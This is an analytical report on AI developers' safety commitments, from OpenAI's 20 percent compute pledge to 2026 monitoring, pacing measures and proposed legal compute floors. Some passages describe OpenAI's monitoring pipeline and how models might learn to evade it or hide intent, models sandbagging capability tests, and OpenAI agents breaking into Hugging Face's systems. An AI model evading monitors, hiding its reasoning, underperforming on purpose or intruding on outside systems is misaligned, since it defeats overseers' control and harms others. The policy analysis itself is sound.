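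On 22 July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to "research on AI safety". If so, they asked him to describe the steps OpenAI was taking, and if not, to give the percentage it did dedicate to safety research. OpenAI could therefore answer yes without giving a figure. The senators also described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, although OpenAI had made it for superintelligence alignment.

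Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter described a commitment of "at least 20 percent" of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured", and said OpenAI had always meant it to go to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* includes a post on X from 1 August in which Altman restated the pledge, whose wording had changed quite a lot in thirteen months.

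| When | Who | Share | Of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| July 2024 | Five senators | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| July 2024 | Kwon | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |
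| August 2024 | Altman | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | "Safety efforts across the entire company" | None given |

Altman probably meant a fifth of the 2023 stock and left out the qualification, since he introduced his version with "as we said last july". Without that qualification, it could mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be a far larger promise. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* then reported that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20%", which changed the figure from a minimum to a maximum.

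OpenAI had a point that the pledge was not limited to the Superalignment team. Leike and Sutskever had called the team their "chief basic research bet" and had written that they expected "many teams to contribute", so a project on superintelligence alignment in another department would have counted from the beginning. Kahn's evidence about one team therefore does not prove by itself that OpenAI fell short, though his sources did not say that the missing chips had gone to similar work elsewhere.

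The change of purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 Leike and Sutskever wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on making products such as ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. The 20 percent was not meant for that existing work, but "safety efforts across the entire company" would naturally include all of it.

An imaginary lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 2 units to study the alignment of superintelligence, 3 to test new models for dangerous abilities, 4 to train current models to refuse harmful requests, 5 for research on misuse and bias, and 6 to run filters that check customers' conversations. Its safety share is 2 percent under the purpose stated in 2023 and 20 percent under Altman's, so the lab can meet the target by relabelling work it already does.

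Altman also wrote "efforts" where the senators had written "research". Running a filter is a safety effort but hardly research, and its cost rises with the number of conversations it checks. If a company counts its filters, or monitors like those OpenAI now runs on its own models, its safety spending can rise each year simply because people use its models more. Such spending may well prevent harm, but it doesn't replace research into controlling a superintelligence, which was the pledge's original purpose.

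Whether OpenAI has kept its promise depends on the choice of base and purpose. Under the smallest base in the growth example, 20 units over four years, and the 2024 purpose, all of OpenAI's safety efforts together would have to use 0.8 percent of its compute, and it would be surprising if they did not. If the largest base and the 2023 purpose apply instead, OpenAI would need to spend a fifth of its whole fleet on superintelligence alignment every year, and nothing in the reports about the team suggests that it came near this. The most natural reading of the original sentence is that a fifth of the 2023 machines would be in constant use for superintelligence alignment. On that reading, OpenAI was almost certainly behind in the first year, though it could have argued that it still had three years to catch up.

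### What OpenAI has offered since

The four years end in July 2027, so on its original terms the pledge has not expired. In the 2024 letter, OpenAI said it continued to uphold the commitment.

In late November 2026 the first twenty entries on OpenAI's *Research and releases* included safety work on monitoring models, outside assessments, reporting misalignment and safety cases for training frontier models. None of the twenty titles or summaries mentioned a share of compute. A few days later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities, but these limits did not concern developers' spending. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

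OpenAI may have decided that such conditions are more useful than a spending share. That would be reasonable, since the amount of compute alignment needs was a guess in 2023. But it would be a reason to replace the pledge openly and report how much compute the company had provided by then.

### Why the pledge did not bind

The pledge had some features of a commitment device. It was public, came from the company itself, and included a number. Without the number, Kahn would have had only a complaint about tight budgets to report, and the senators would have had little to ask about.

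The pledge's most basic fault was that nobody could tell when OpenAI had broken it. To check, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had in 2023, how much of that was being used for the promised purpose, and how much was due by a given date. OpenAI published none of these figures. The lack of a schedule did particular harm because a company under pressure could reasonably say, until the last quarter, that it would provide the chips later. An annual minimum would have exposed a shortfall in July 2024, with three years left to correct it.

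The people with the strongest interest in the promise did not control the chips. Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement, but the team had to ask other executives for compute every quarter, and those executives were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research. OpenAI could have reserved a cluster for alignment and let the team decide what to run on it. An executive who wanted the chips back would then have had to take them away, which is more visible than refusing a request. This would not have fully protected the team's compute, because the company could still disband the team.

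It was also hard for outsiders to find out whether OpenAI had kept the pledge. The announcement invited machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, and the promise of plentiful compute would have been a good reason to accept. These recruits were well placed to notice a breach, but those who left could lose their shares if they criticised the company. In the 2024 letter, OpenAI promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they bound both sides. That made it easier for former employees to speak, but it did not give outsiders any figures on compute.

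The announcement set no penalty for missing the pledge. OpenAI was embarrassed, though only after the team had gone, and it received a letter from five senators, which it answered without disclosing a percentage. The affair may also have made safety researchers less willing to work there, which may have harmed the company more. In Kahn's account, however, the prospect of these consequences did not change OpenAI's decisions about chips while the team existed.

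A stronger pledge could have been simple. OpenAI could have promised that until July 2027 a named group would control at least a stated number of chip-hours each quarter for superintelligence alignment, that an outside auditor would publish the amount used, and that OpenAI would give independent researchers twice any shortfall. It would have had to define alignment research in advance and accept that the chips might sit idle in some quarters. To keep the share from falling, it would also have had to raise the number as it acquired more chips. OpenAI might reasonably have refused such terms, but people would then have known in 2023 how firm the 20 percent pledge was.

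## What developers have offered instead of a fixed share

OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge alone. Sixteen days later, on 21 July 2023, it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft in making voluntary commitments at the White House. None of these commitments specified a share of resources, so a company could meet them by spending a little on each. The companies promised to advance research on interpretability and on making models harder to misuse, to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model.

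### Three more agreements without a number

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce such risks, and to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out the commitments.

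The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Companies that sign the chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing those risks resources appropriate to the risks. The chapter lists people, money, information and computing power as resources, but doesn't specify amounts. Signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

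The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to run controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

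| Agreement | What the companies are to support | How much |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Research on interpretability, misuse, bias and privacy, and security for model weights | No amount |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Assessing severe risks and keeping them below set levels | "Sufficient resources" |
| EU code, safety chapter, July 2025 | The people responsible for managing systemic risks | Resources appropriate to the risks |
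| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and a board committee | No amount |

None of the four agreements sets a fraction of compute, staff or money for safety. Their emphasis also moved over the three years, from research in the first agreement to managing particular models in the later ones.

### What "appropriate resources" requires

A demand for one third of the research budget is a fixed rule, while "appropriate resources" is a standard that depends on how much safety work a model needs. To apply it, a company has to identify the model's risks, decide which tests and safeguards they call for, put particular people in charge, and give them enough staff, money, information and compute to do the work properly.

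Suppose that testing a model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks takes 12 evaluators and 3 units of compute, and that monitoring the model in use takes another 4 units. The appropriate amount is 12 evaluators and 7 units of compute, whatever the size of the lab. Those 7 units are 14 percent of the compute at a lab with 50 units and 1.4 percent at a lab with 500. If the next model is more dangerous and needs twice as much testing, the compute requirement rises to 10 units even if the lab has not grown. A fixed share of 20 percent would give safety staff 10 units at the small lab and 100 at the large one, for both models.

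The standard can therefore adjust to how dangerous a model is, which a fixed share cannot. But it does little to support open-ended research. A lab could give its evaluators everything they ask for and still spend nothing on learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people, because that research is not part of testing any particular model. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge for this kind of research.

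A standard also lets the company make the first judgment. A lab that rates its model as low-risk can call a small team appropriate, and an outsider who disagrees has to show that the risk is higher before arguing about resources. Some evidence would still exist, such as tests that the lab cut short for lack of chips, or requests for compute that its managers refused. Such requests were central to the complaints about OpenAI's Superalignment team. If OpenAI had promised that team appropriate resources instead of 20 percent, the refusals would have been direct evidence of a breach.

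Of the four agreements, only the EU code is backed by a law. The AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the September 2026 accord is voluntary. Its outside auditors could find that a control does not work, perhaps because of a shortage of staff or chips, but a company whose controls work has done what it agreed to do, however little it spends. The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards and accepted that turning some of the steps into law might make sense, so the accord could still lead to a minimum level of resources.

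### OpenAI's monitoring bill

OpenAI and Anthropic moved resources toward safety in 2026. OpenAI's changes came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, in July. In mid-August it announced a larger monitoring system and estimated that it would use "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

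In OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz reproduces, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use much more compute. They examine the model's actions, any reasoning it has written down and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the case looks like a serious security violation, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

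OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, during evaluation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For Astra, the more capable model it was preparing to release, OpenAI also requires monitoring of all other inference with tools. Before August, it focused on the uses it thought riskiest and left some tool use unmonitored.

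The 20 percent is a fraction of monitored inference, so monitoring takes a smaller fraction of all OpenAI's compute:

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × monitored inference's share of all compute.

If 30 of every 100 units of compute run monitored inference, monitoring uses another 6. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would stay below 20 percent of the total, because the total includes the monitors' own compute. About 83 units would run the monitored inference and 17 would run the monitoring. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, so nobody outside the company can work out the true figure.

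As with Anthropic's 6 percent, people soon stopped saying what the 20 percent was a share of. Three weeks later The Next Web itself wrote of "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring" without giving the base. The number also matched the one in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which added to the confusion. When Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, remarked on the 20 percent, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon jokingly replied "superalignment achieved". The 2023 pledge was for research, whereas most of the monitoring chips are used to watch for problems, even if OpenAI learns something from what the monitors catch.

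Several people doubted how much protection this would provide. roon listed ordinary ways for monitoring to fail: the software goes down, or false alarms come so often that staff stop reading them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project raised a subtler problem. If OpenAI catches a model hacking during training, stops that attempt and lets the rest of the training continue, the surviving attempts are the ones the monitors did not catch, so the training may gradually favour models that are good at evading monitors. Micah Carroll of OpenAI answered that the company was trying to be careful about this and still had details to work out. OpenAI's research in 2025 had found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning during training could teach it to hide its intent.

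OpenAI said it would treat the cost of the monitoring as part of its internal research and not pass it on to customers. That is a real expense for a company that does not expect a profit until at least 2030. Mowshowitz thought the plan inadequate but still took the expense as evidence that OpenAI was serious.

### Where the restricted chips went

According to Mowshowitz, Altman said in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research as well as to the new monitoring systems, but he gave no figure.

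A figure for the shift would not reveal OpenAI's safety share unless the starting share were also known. A lab that goes from 2 to 10 percent and a lab that goes from 12 to 20 percent have both moved 8 points. Outsiders would also need to know how much of the compute went to monitoring. If monitored inference took a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring alone would use 5 percent, and a shift of that size could happen without any additional alignment research. Altman's remark suggests that alignment research got some of the compute, though he did not say how much.

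In September OpenAI published a chart that shows more about how compute moves inside a developer. On 7 August, early tests suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to higher-security environments. Many jobs that used Astra could not run there and had to stop. The Next Web reports that the allocation of AI chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

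The three percentages imply that the other models started with nearly three times as many chips, which is why a rise of 17.2 percent could offset most of a fall of 59.2 percent. For every 100 units in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, the change was roughly as follows.

| | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
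| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Within a week, OpenAI had found other uses for about 13 of the 15 units that Astra gave up. OpenAI explained that compute remains valuable after new controls arrive and moves to other uses. Demand for it was high. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage were each using more than $7,000.

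The Next Web's reporter seems too harsh in taking the chart as a measurement of how little a safety restriction achieves, even in a company that wants it to work. OpenAI imposed the restriction to keep a possibly dangerous model in secure environments, and use of the model fell by more than half. If the other models were less useful for research, switching to them may have slowed OpenAI down even though its chips stayed in use. But restricting one model was plainly a weak way to slow AI research in general, at least over the single week in the chart.

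The chart also sorts the chips by model, not purpose, so some of the 13 units may have gone to safety. Alignment researchers can do a good deal with older models, and OpenAI was expanding its monitoring at the time. But the units may equally have gone to experiments meant to make the next model more capable. Restricting something else will therefore not necessarily help safety research. Unless a company also decides where the freed chips should go, they go to whichever team has the next most valuable use for them, and the Superalignment team's earlier history suggests that this will often not be the alignment researchers.

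### Anthropic's people and calendar

In August, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. By the end of November, it had decided on a delay of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies now needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" and outlined a plan for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking by itself.

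Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in August, and was moving more than 100 others in November, some of them senior team leaders. The August group came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining (the long first stage of training) and inference.

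These figures are head counts, and converting them to shares would require knowing how many people work on each side. Moving existing staff does count for more than hiring, though. If a lab with 900 people in capability research and 100 in safety hires 100 more safety researchers, the safety share of staff rises from 10 to 18 percent and capability research carries on as before. If it moves 100 people across instead, the safety share rises to 20 percent and capability research loses a ninth of its staff. The people who move also know how the company trains its models, which helps in making that training safer. However, much of their work at Anthropic will be security. The company has repaired over 18,000 of its own security flaws and is building restricted computing clusters that would make its models harder to steal. This work protects the public from thieves who would misuse the models,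 but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company already had a strong commercial reason to do it.

The additional staff are expected to produce results before the next large training run. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the work was not good enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

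Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security researchers may use the model as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, to prevent a process in which each model builds the next without human involvement.

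The waiting period is the closest of Anthropic's measures to a reserved resource, since for two weeks the best model is available for safety research but not for capability research. But it reserves access to a model rather than chips, so capability researchers can keep using the previous model with as much compute as before, much as OpenAI's researchers did when they lost Astra. They lose only the new model's advantage over the old one for 14 days, though that could still be a lot if the new model is much better at research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent weeks inside Anthropic that autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to help from AI.

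*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of how much time these measures gain, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
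| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thought slightly too low. The number is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so its researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in January. A wait that recurs with every new model has more time to add up. All of these numbers are forecasts from a model, and Lifland describes the ranges around the estimates for the longer wait as wide, so the ordering of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days.

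Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, the waiting period, and a rule that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. None of these sets a minimum share for safety, so each developer would decide how much to spend on meeting the law's conditions.

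### How long the changes last

The announcements of 2026 mixed things the companies had done once with things they said they would keep doing.

| Measure | Kind | How it could end or shrink |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves compute to safety | One-off | Managers give the chips to other teams |
| OpenAI monitors its most capable models | Standing requirement | Monitoring gets cheaper, or OpenAI narrows the requirement |
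| Anthropic reassigns staff | One-off | People move back, or new hires go mostly to capability research |
| Anthropic delays a training run | One-off | The run starts |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | Standing, but an experiment | Anthropic ends the experiment |

Neither of the standing measures fixes an amount. OpenAI promised to monitor certain work and expects the monitoring to use 20 percent. If better software halved that share, OpenAI could still do everything it promised. A promise to devote 20 percent to monitoring would have removed the reason to look for such savings.

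The one-off shifts are more fragile. A company that moves 100 people to safety this year and hires 500 capability researchers next year has broken no promise, but its safety share may end up lower than it was before the move. Compute is even easier to move back, because no staff have to be reassigned. The amounts may also have been right only for the emergency that prompted them. OpenAI had just discovered serious faults in its own systems, and it would be strange to hold its spending at that month's level for years.

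The best argument for the developers' approach is that it lets them shift resources as they learn more. In 2026 both companies learned things within a few months that they could not have known when they made their annual plans, and they moved people and chips accordingly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the company's pause on similar grounds. She argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a safety bar rather than imposing a delay of fixed length. By the same reasoning, a fixed share may be too small in a crisis and wasteful at other times.

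Amodei offers another reason to rely on example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. If this works as well as he believes, one developer can raise standards across the industry without any quota. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the mechanism is real but points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster.

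The security researcher Joshua Saxe saw OpenAI's pause as ordinary self-interest, since no company wants to train models that break out of their containers and expose it to lawsuits. He thought it fortunate that safety did not depend on enlightened leaders. Mowshowitz agreed in part. He thought developers had spent so little on alignment and oversight that they were now losing money as a result, and that OpenAI was moving toward the level of caution that would have served its own interests all along. If they are right, the shifts of 2026 are weak evidence of whether a developer would pay for safety work that mainly benefits other people, which is the work a fixed share was proposed to fund.

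Self-interest also works better in some companies than in others. Mowshowitz claimed that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had no safety team, and considered it lucky that the least careful developers had so far also been less capable. Google, Meta and xAI signed the September accord, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step", but its terms let each company decide how much to spend.

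Outsiders also have trouble confirming any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October registration statement. The commentary treats this as a sign of marketing, since the same delay was presented as an example of leadership once the shares were on sale. But the filing also makes the delay more credible, as the commentary concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

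The evidence for the 14-day wait is weaker. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. According to Tech Trenches, the essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Evaluators inside the company could do this, but Mowshowitz writes that evaluators at the leading labs have not had the same full access as employees, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets.

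There was no clear sign that investors minded the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches cautions that the rise cannot be credited to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that same day. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", and Anthropic may well have lost sales that one day's share price would not reflect. A longer delay, while a rival was taking its customers, would test investors' patience more.

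Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected its duration and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Amodei warned against relying on self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". He and Lifland both want legal limits, but of different kinds. Amodei would block models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge safeguards well enough for that, and would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research.

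## The August 2026 proposal for legally required compute shares

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had proposed a legal limit of this kind in August. It suggested that the US government require every frontier AI company to devote minimum shares of its compute to running models for outside customers and to safety research that the company publishes. Its example is 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

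Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, according to Semafor's *View*. The group had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold back frontier research for a time. Semafor's reporter thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", since world leaders would have to set aside their own interests. Then more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. The group spent most of the following week working out what the United States could do alone, and called the results tentative.

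The group would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It would then replace the pause with either the compute floors or a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research. Eventually it would prefer a limit on the risk each company runs per month.

### What the floors require

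In Gan's typical lab, the floors would cut capability research from 50 of every 100 units of compute to 5. Compute for customers would rise from 45 units to 70, and compute for safety from 5 to 25. The AI Futures Project notes that the customer floor alone could slow capability research, as could a high enough safety floor. It combines the two so that companies can keep earning revenue while safety research grows.

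Anthropic would have to change more than the typical lab. At most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and that share would have to rise to at least two and a half times its current level. Gan points out that a large minimum share for customers depends on their being able to use that much compute. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve at today's prices, and a company with spare capacity could charge less. If demand still fell short, the company would have to leave chips idle.

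The rule would also have to specify what compute the shares are fractions of. In an illustrative breakdown that Dean and Larsen published in November, 7 percent of a company's compute is idle, because some chips are spares, out of service or not yet in use. Since the two floors add up to 95 percent, the idle chips alone would put that company in breach even if it did no capability research. The shares therefore only make sense as fractions of the compute in use. Another 4 percent of the company's compute runs filters that check for misuse, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as serving customers.

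A company might also use its customer share to advance its own research. It could run its models for an outside firm that generates training data and sells it back, or train on the logs of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how the company used its chips, although the group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

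### A duty on every company

OpenAI's 2023 pledge bound only OpenAI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to slow down first because every week it holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. A law that holds every company back weakens this reason for not slowing down. In the earlier example of two labs with 10 spare units each, a floor that binds both would lead both to choose safety, the better result for each, without either having to trust the other.

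The two floors would also limit capability research. A safety pledge alone does not, since the company can take the chips for safety work from customers. If the law reserves 95 percent of compute for customers and safety, the company has to take most of those chips from capability research.

The same percentages would affect some companies more than others. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked how the government would enforce the rules on start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. A start-up with chips for research and no product cannot use 70 percent of them to serve customers. It would have to get an exemption, launch a product, or nearly stop its research.

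### Publication in place of classification

To enforce a safety floor, an auditor would ordinarily have to decide which research counts as safety, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very hard. Following an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, the group proposes a simpler check of whether the company has published the work. By default, companies would have to publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety share.

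The economic argument is that a company has little reason to do capability research it cannot keep to itself. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in compute and finds a better way to train models. If the company keeps the method secret, it gains $30 million in business, mostly from rivals. If it publishes the method, its rivals improve too and it gains only $4 million, less than the experiment cost. It would therefore run the experiment only if it could keep the method secret. Publication also lets outsiders notice if a company is plainly breaking the rule.

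But this argument assumes that the lab could keep the $10 million. Under a binding floor, it has to spend the money on published research or give the compute away. If published interpretability work brings the lab $1 million and published capability work brings it $4 million, it still does better with capability work. A lab well ahead of its rivals might avoid publishing capability work that would help them catch up, but a lab that is behind has less to lose. Publication therefore keeps companies from hiding their most valuable research in the safety share, but it does not by itself make them choose safety research. Nor does it stop them from relabelling work they would have published anyway, such as routine model evaluations.

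Requiring companies to publish more of their safety research makes the floor easier to enforce but can make the research less relevant. A company that had to publish all its code and intermediate results might keep its newest models and methods out of its safety experiments so that rivals could not copy them. For example, a safety team might want to test whether a new monitor can catch the company's best model sabotaging its own code. If publishing the experiment would reveal how that model works, the team may have to use an older one, and the results may not hold for the best model.

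The AI Futures Project's answer is to publish by default and allow exceptions. Auditors would approve in advance certain kinds of code that companies could withhold, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and be instructed to make sure that any progress in capability was still published. This would help, but it brings back some of the judgment that publication was meant to avoid, because auditors have to recognize progress in capability before they can insist on its release.

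The group considers another arrangement competitive with this one. A company could keep its safety research private. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from it in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor based on that estimate.

A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. The nonprofits, which have no product to improve, would choose the research. The donations would give outside researchers the chips they lack, but they would still need access to frontier models. The nonprofits would also need to grow quickly to use that much compute, since a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 is about $2.2 billion.

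The publication rule is a smaller version of a measure in Plan A that would make all AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* welcomed the larger version because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The AI Futures Project finds it less attractive for one country acting alone, partly because developers elsewhere could read the published research without publishing their own.

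### Starting at 5 percent

The group suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5 percent, which it considers low enough that the result would be acceptable even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. Officials would adjust the exceptions until the research seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25 percent.

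A 5 percent floor would hardly change how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety research, which appears to have used about 4 percent of the company's total compute in its sample week. The main change would be that Anthropic would have to publish the work. A 25 percent floor would require it to devote about six times as large a share to safety.

The AI Futures Project recommends that the government and companies start piloting all its proposals together. It says a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent would have the greatest direct benefits of these pilots and would also let the government and companies work out the details of the publication rule. Everyone on the team favours piloting moderate pacing immediately, but they disagree about whether to slow development sharply now. They are confident that sharp limits would be right once companies have roughly an "Automated Coder", meaning AI that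 fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

The government would also measure what the companies' models could do and adjust the floors accordingly. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project would prefer a measure that includes private tests, which companies cannot prepare for, and focuses on risky abilities such as automating AI research. Auditors would need to see results for internal models as well as released ones.

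Suppose the government wants the best score to rise by no more than 10 points a year, and it rises 8 points in six months. Raising the customer floor from 70 to 72 percent would cut the maximum for capability research from 5 percent to 3. Because a small change in a floor can greatly reduce how much capability research is allowed, a regulator who relied on noisy scores could easily overcorrect.

A company might make a model underperform on these tests to avoid stricter floors. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI systems to search the company's research for attempts to train a model to do badly.

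### How much time the floors would buy

The AI Futures Project ran its example floors through its forecasting model, starting from the Automated Coder. It assumed that companies would use their full 5 percent of compute for capability research, and that safety research, with 25 percent, would help capability research as much as another 5 percent would. Capability research would then advance as if it had 10 percent of all compute, the same share that a 90 percent customer floor with no safety floor would leave. Most of the extra time gained by holding the share constant comes at relatively low capability levels.

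Gan's model gives a rough idea of the size of the delay. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed in the AI Futures Project's worked example. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If capability research gets a constant x percent of compute, the period lasts

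T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)) months.

In the typical lab, x is 50, so T is 18. The other rows apply the same formula to the proposed floors, with customers at 70 percent.

| Safety floor | Effective share for capability research | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, typical lab | 50% | 18 months | None |
| 5%, no spillovers | 25% | 22 months | 4 months |
| 25%, no spillovers | 5% | 33 months | 15 months |
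| 25%, spillovers worth 5% | 10% | 28 months | 10 months |
| 25%, all of it effectively capability research | 30% | 21 months | 3 months |

Even a tenfold cut in capability research would lengthen the period by far less than a factor of ten, because research would start at about a third of its former speed, and after 20 months 5 percent of the larger fleet would provide as much compute as 50 percent did at the start. The delay depends heavily on whether developers actually use safety compute for safety research. If they used none of it that way, the delay would be 3 months instead of 10 or 15.

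The formula also illustrates why so much of the extra time comes early. With an effective share of 10 percent, a model that would have arrived in month 9 arrives in month 16, so 7 of the 10 extra months have passed before companies reach the more dangerous systems. This is one reason the AI Futures Project would rather limit risk directly. (Its November proposal, by Dean and Larsen, estimates a delay of about a year from capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027.)

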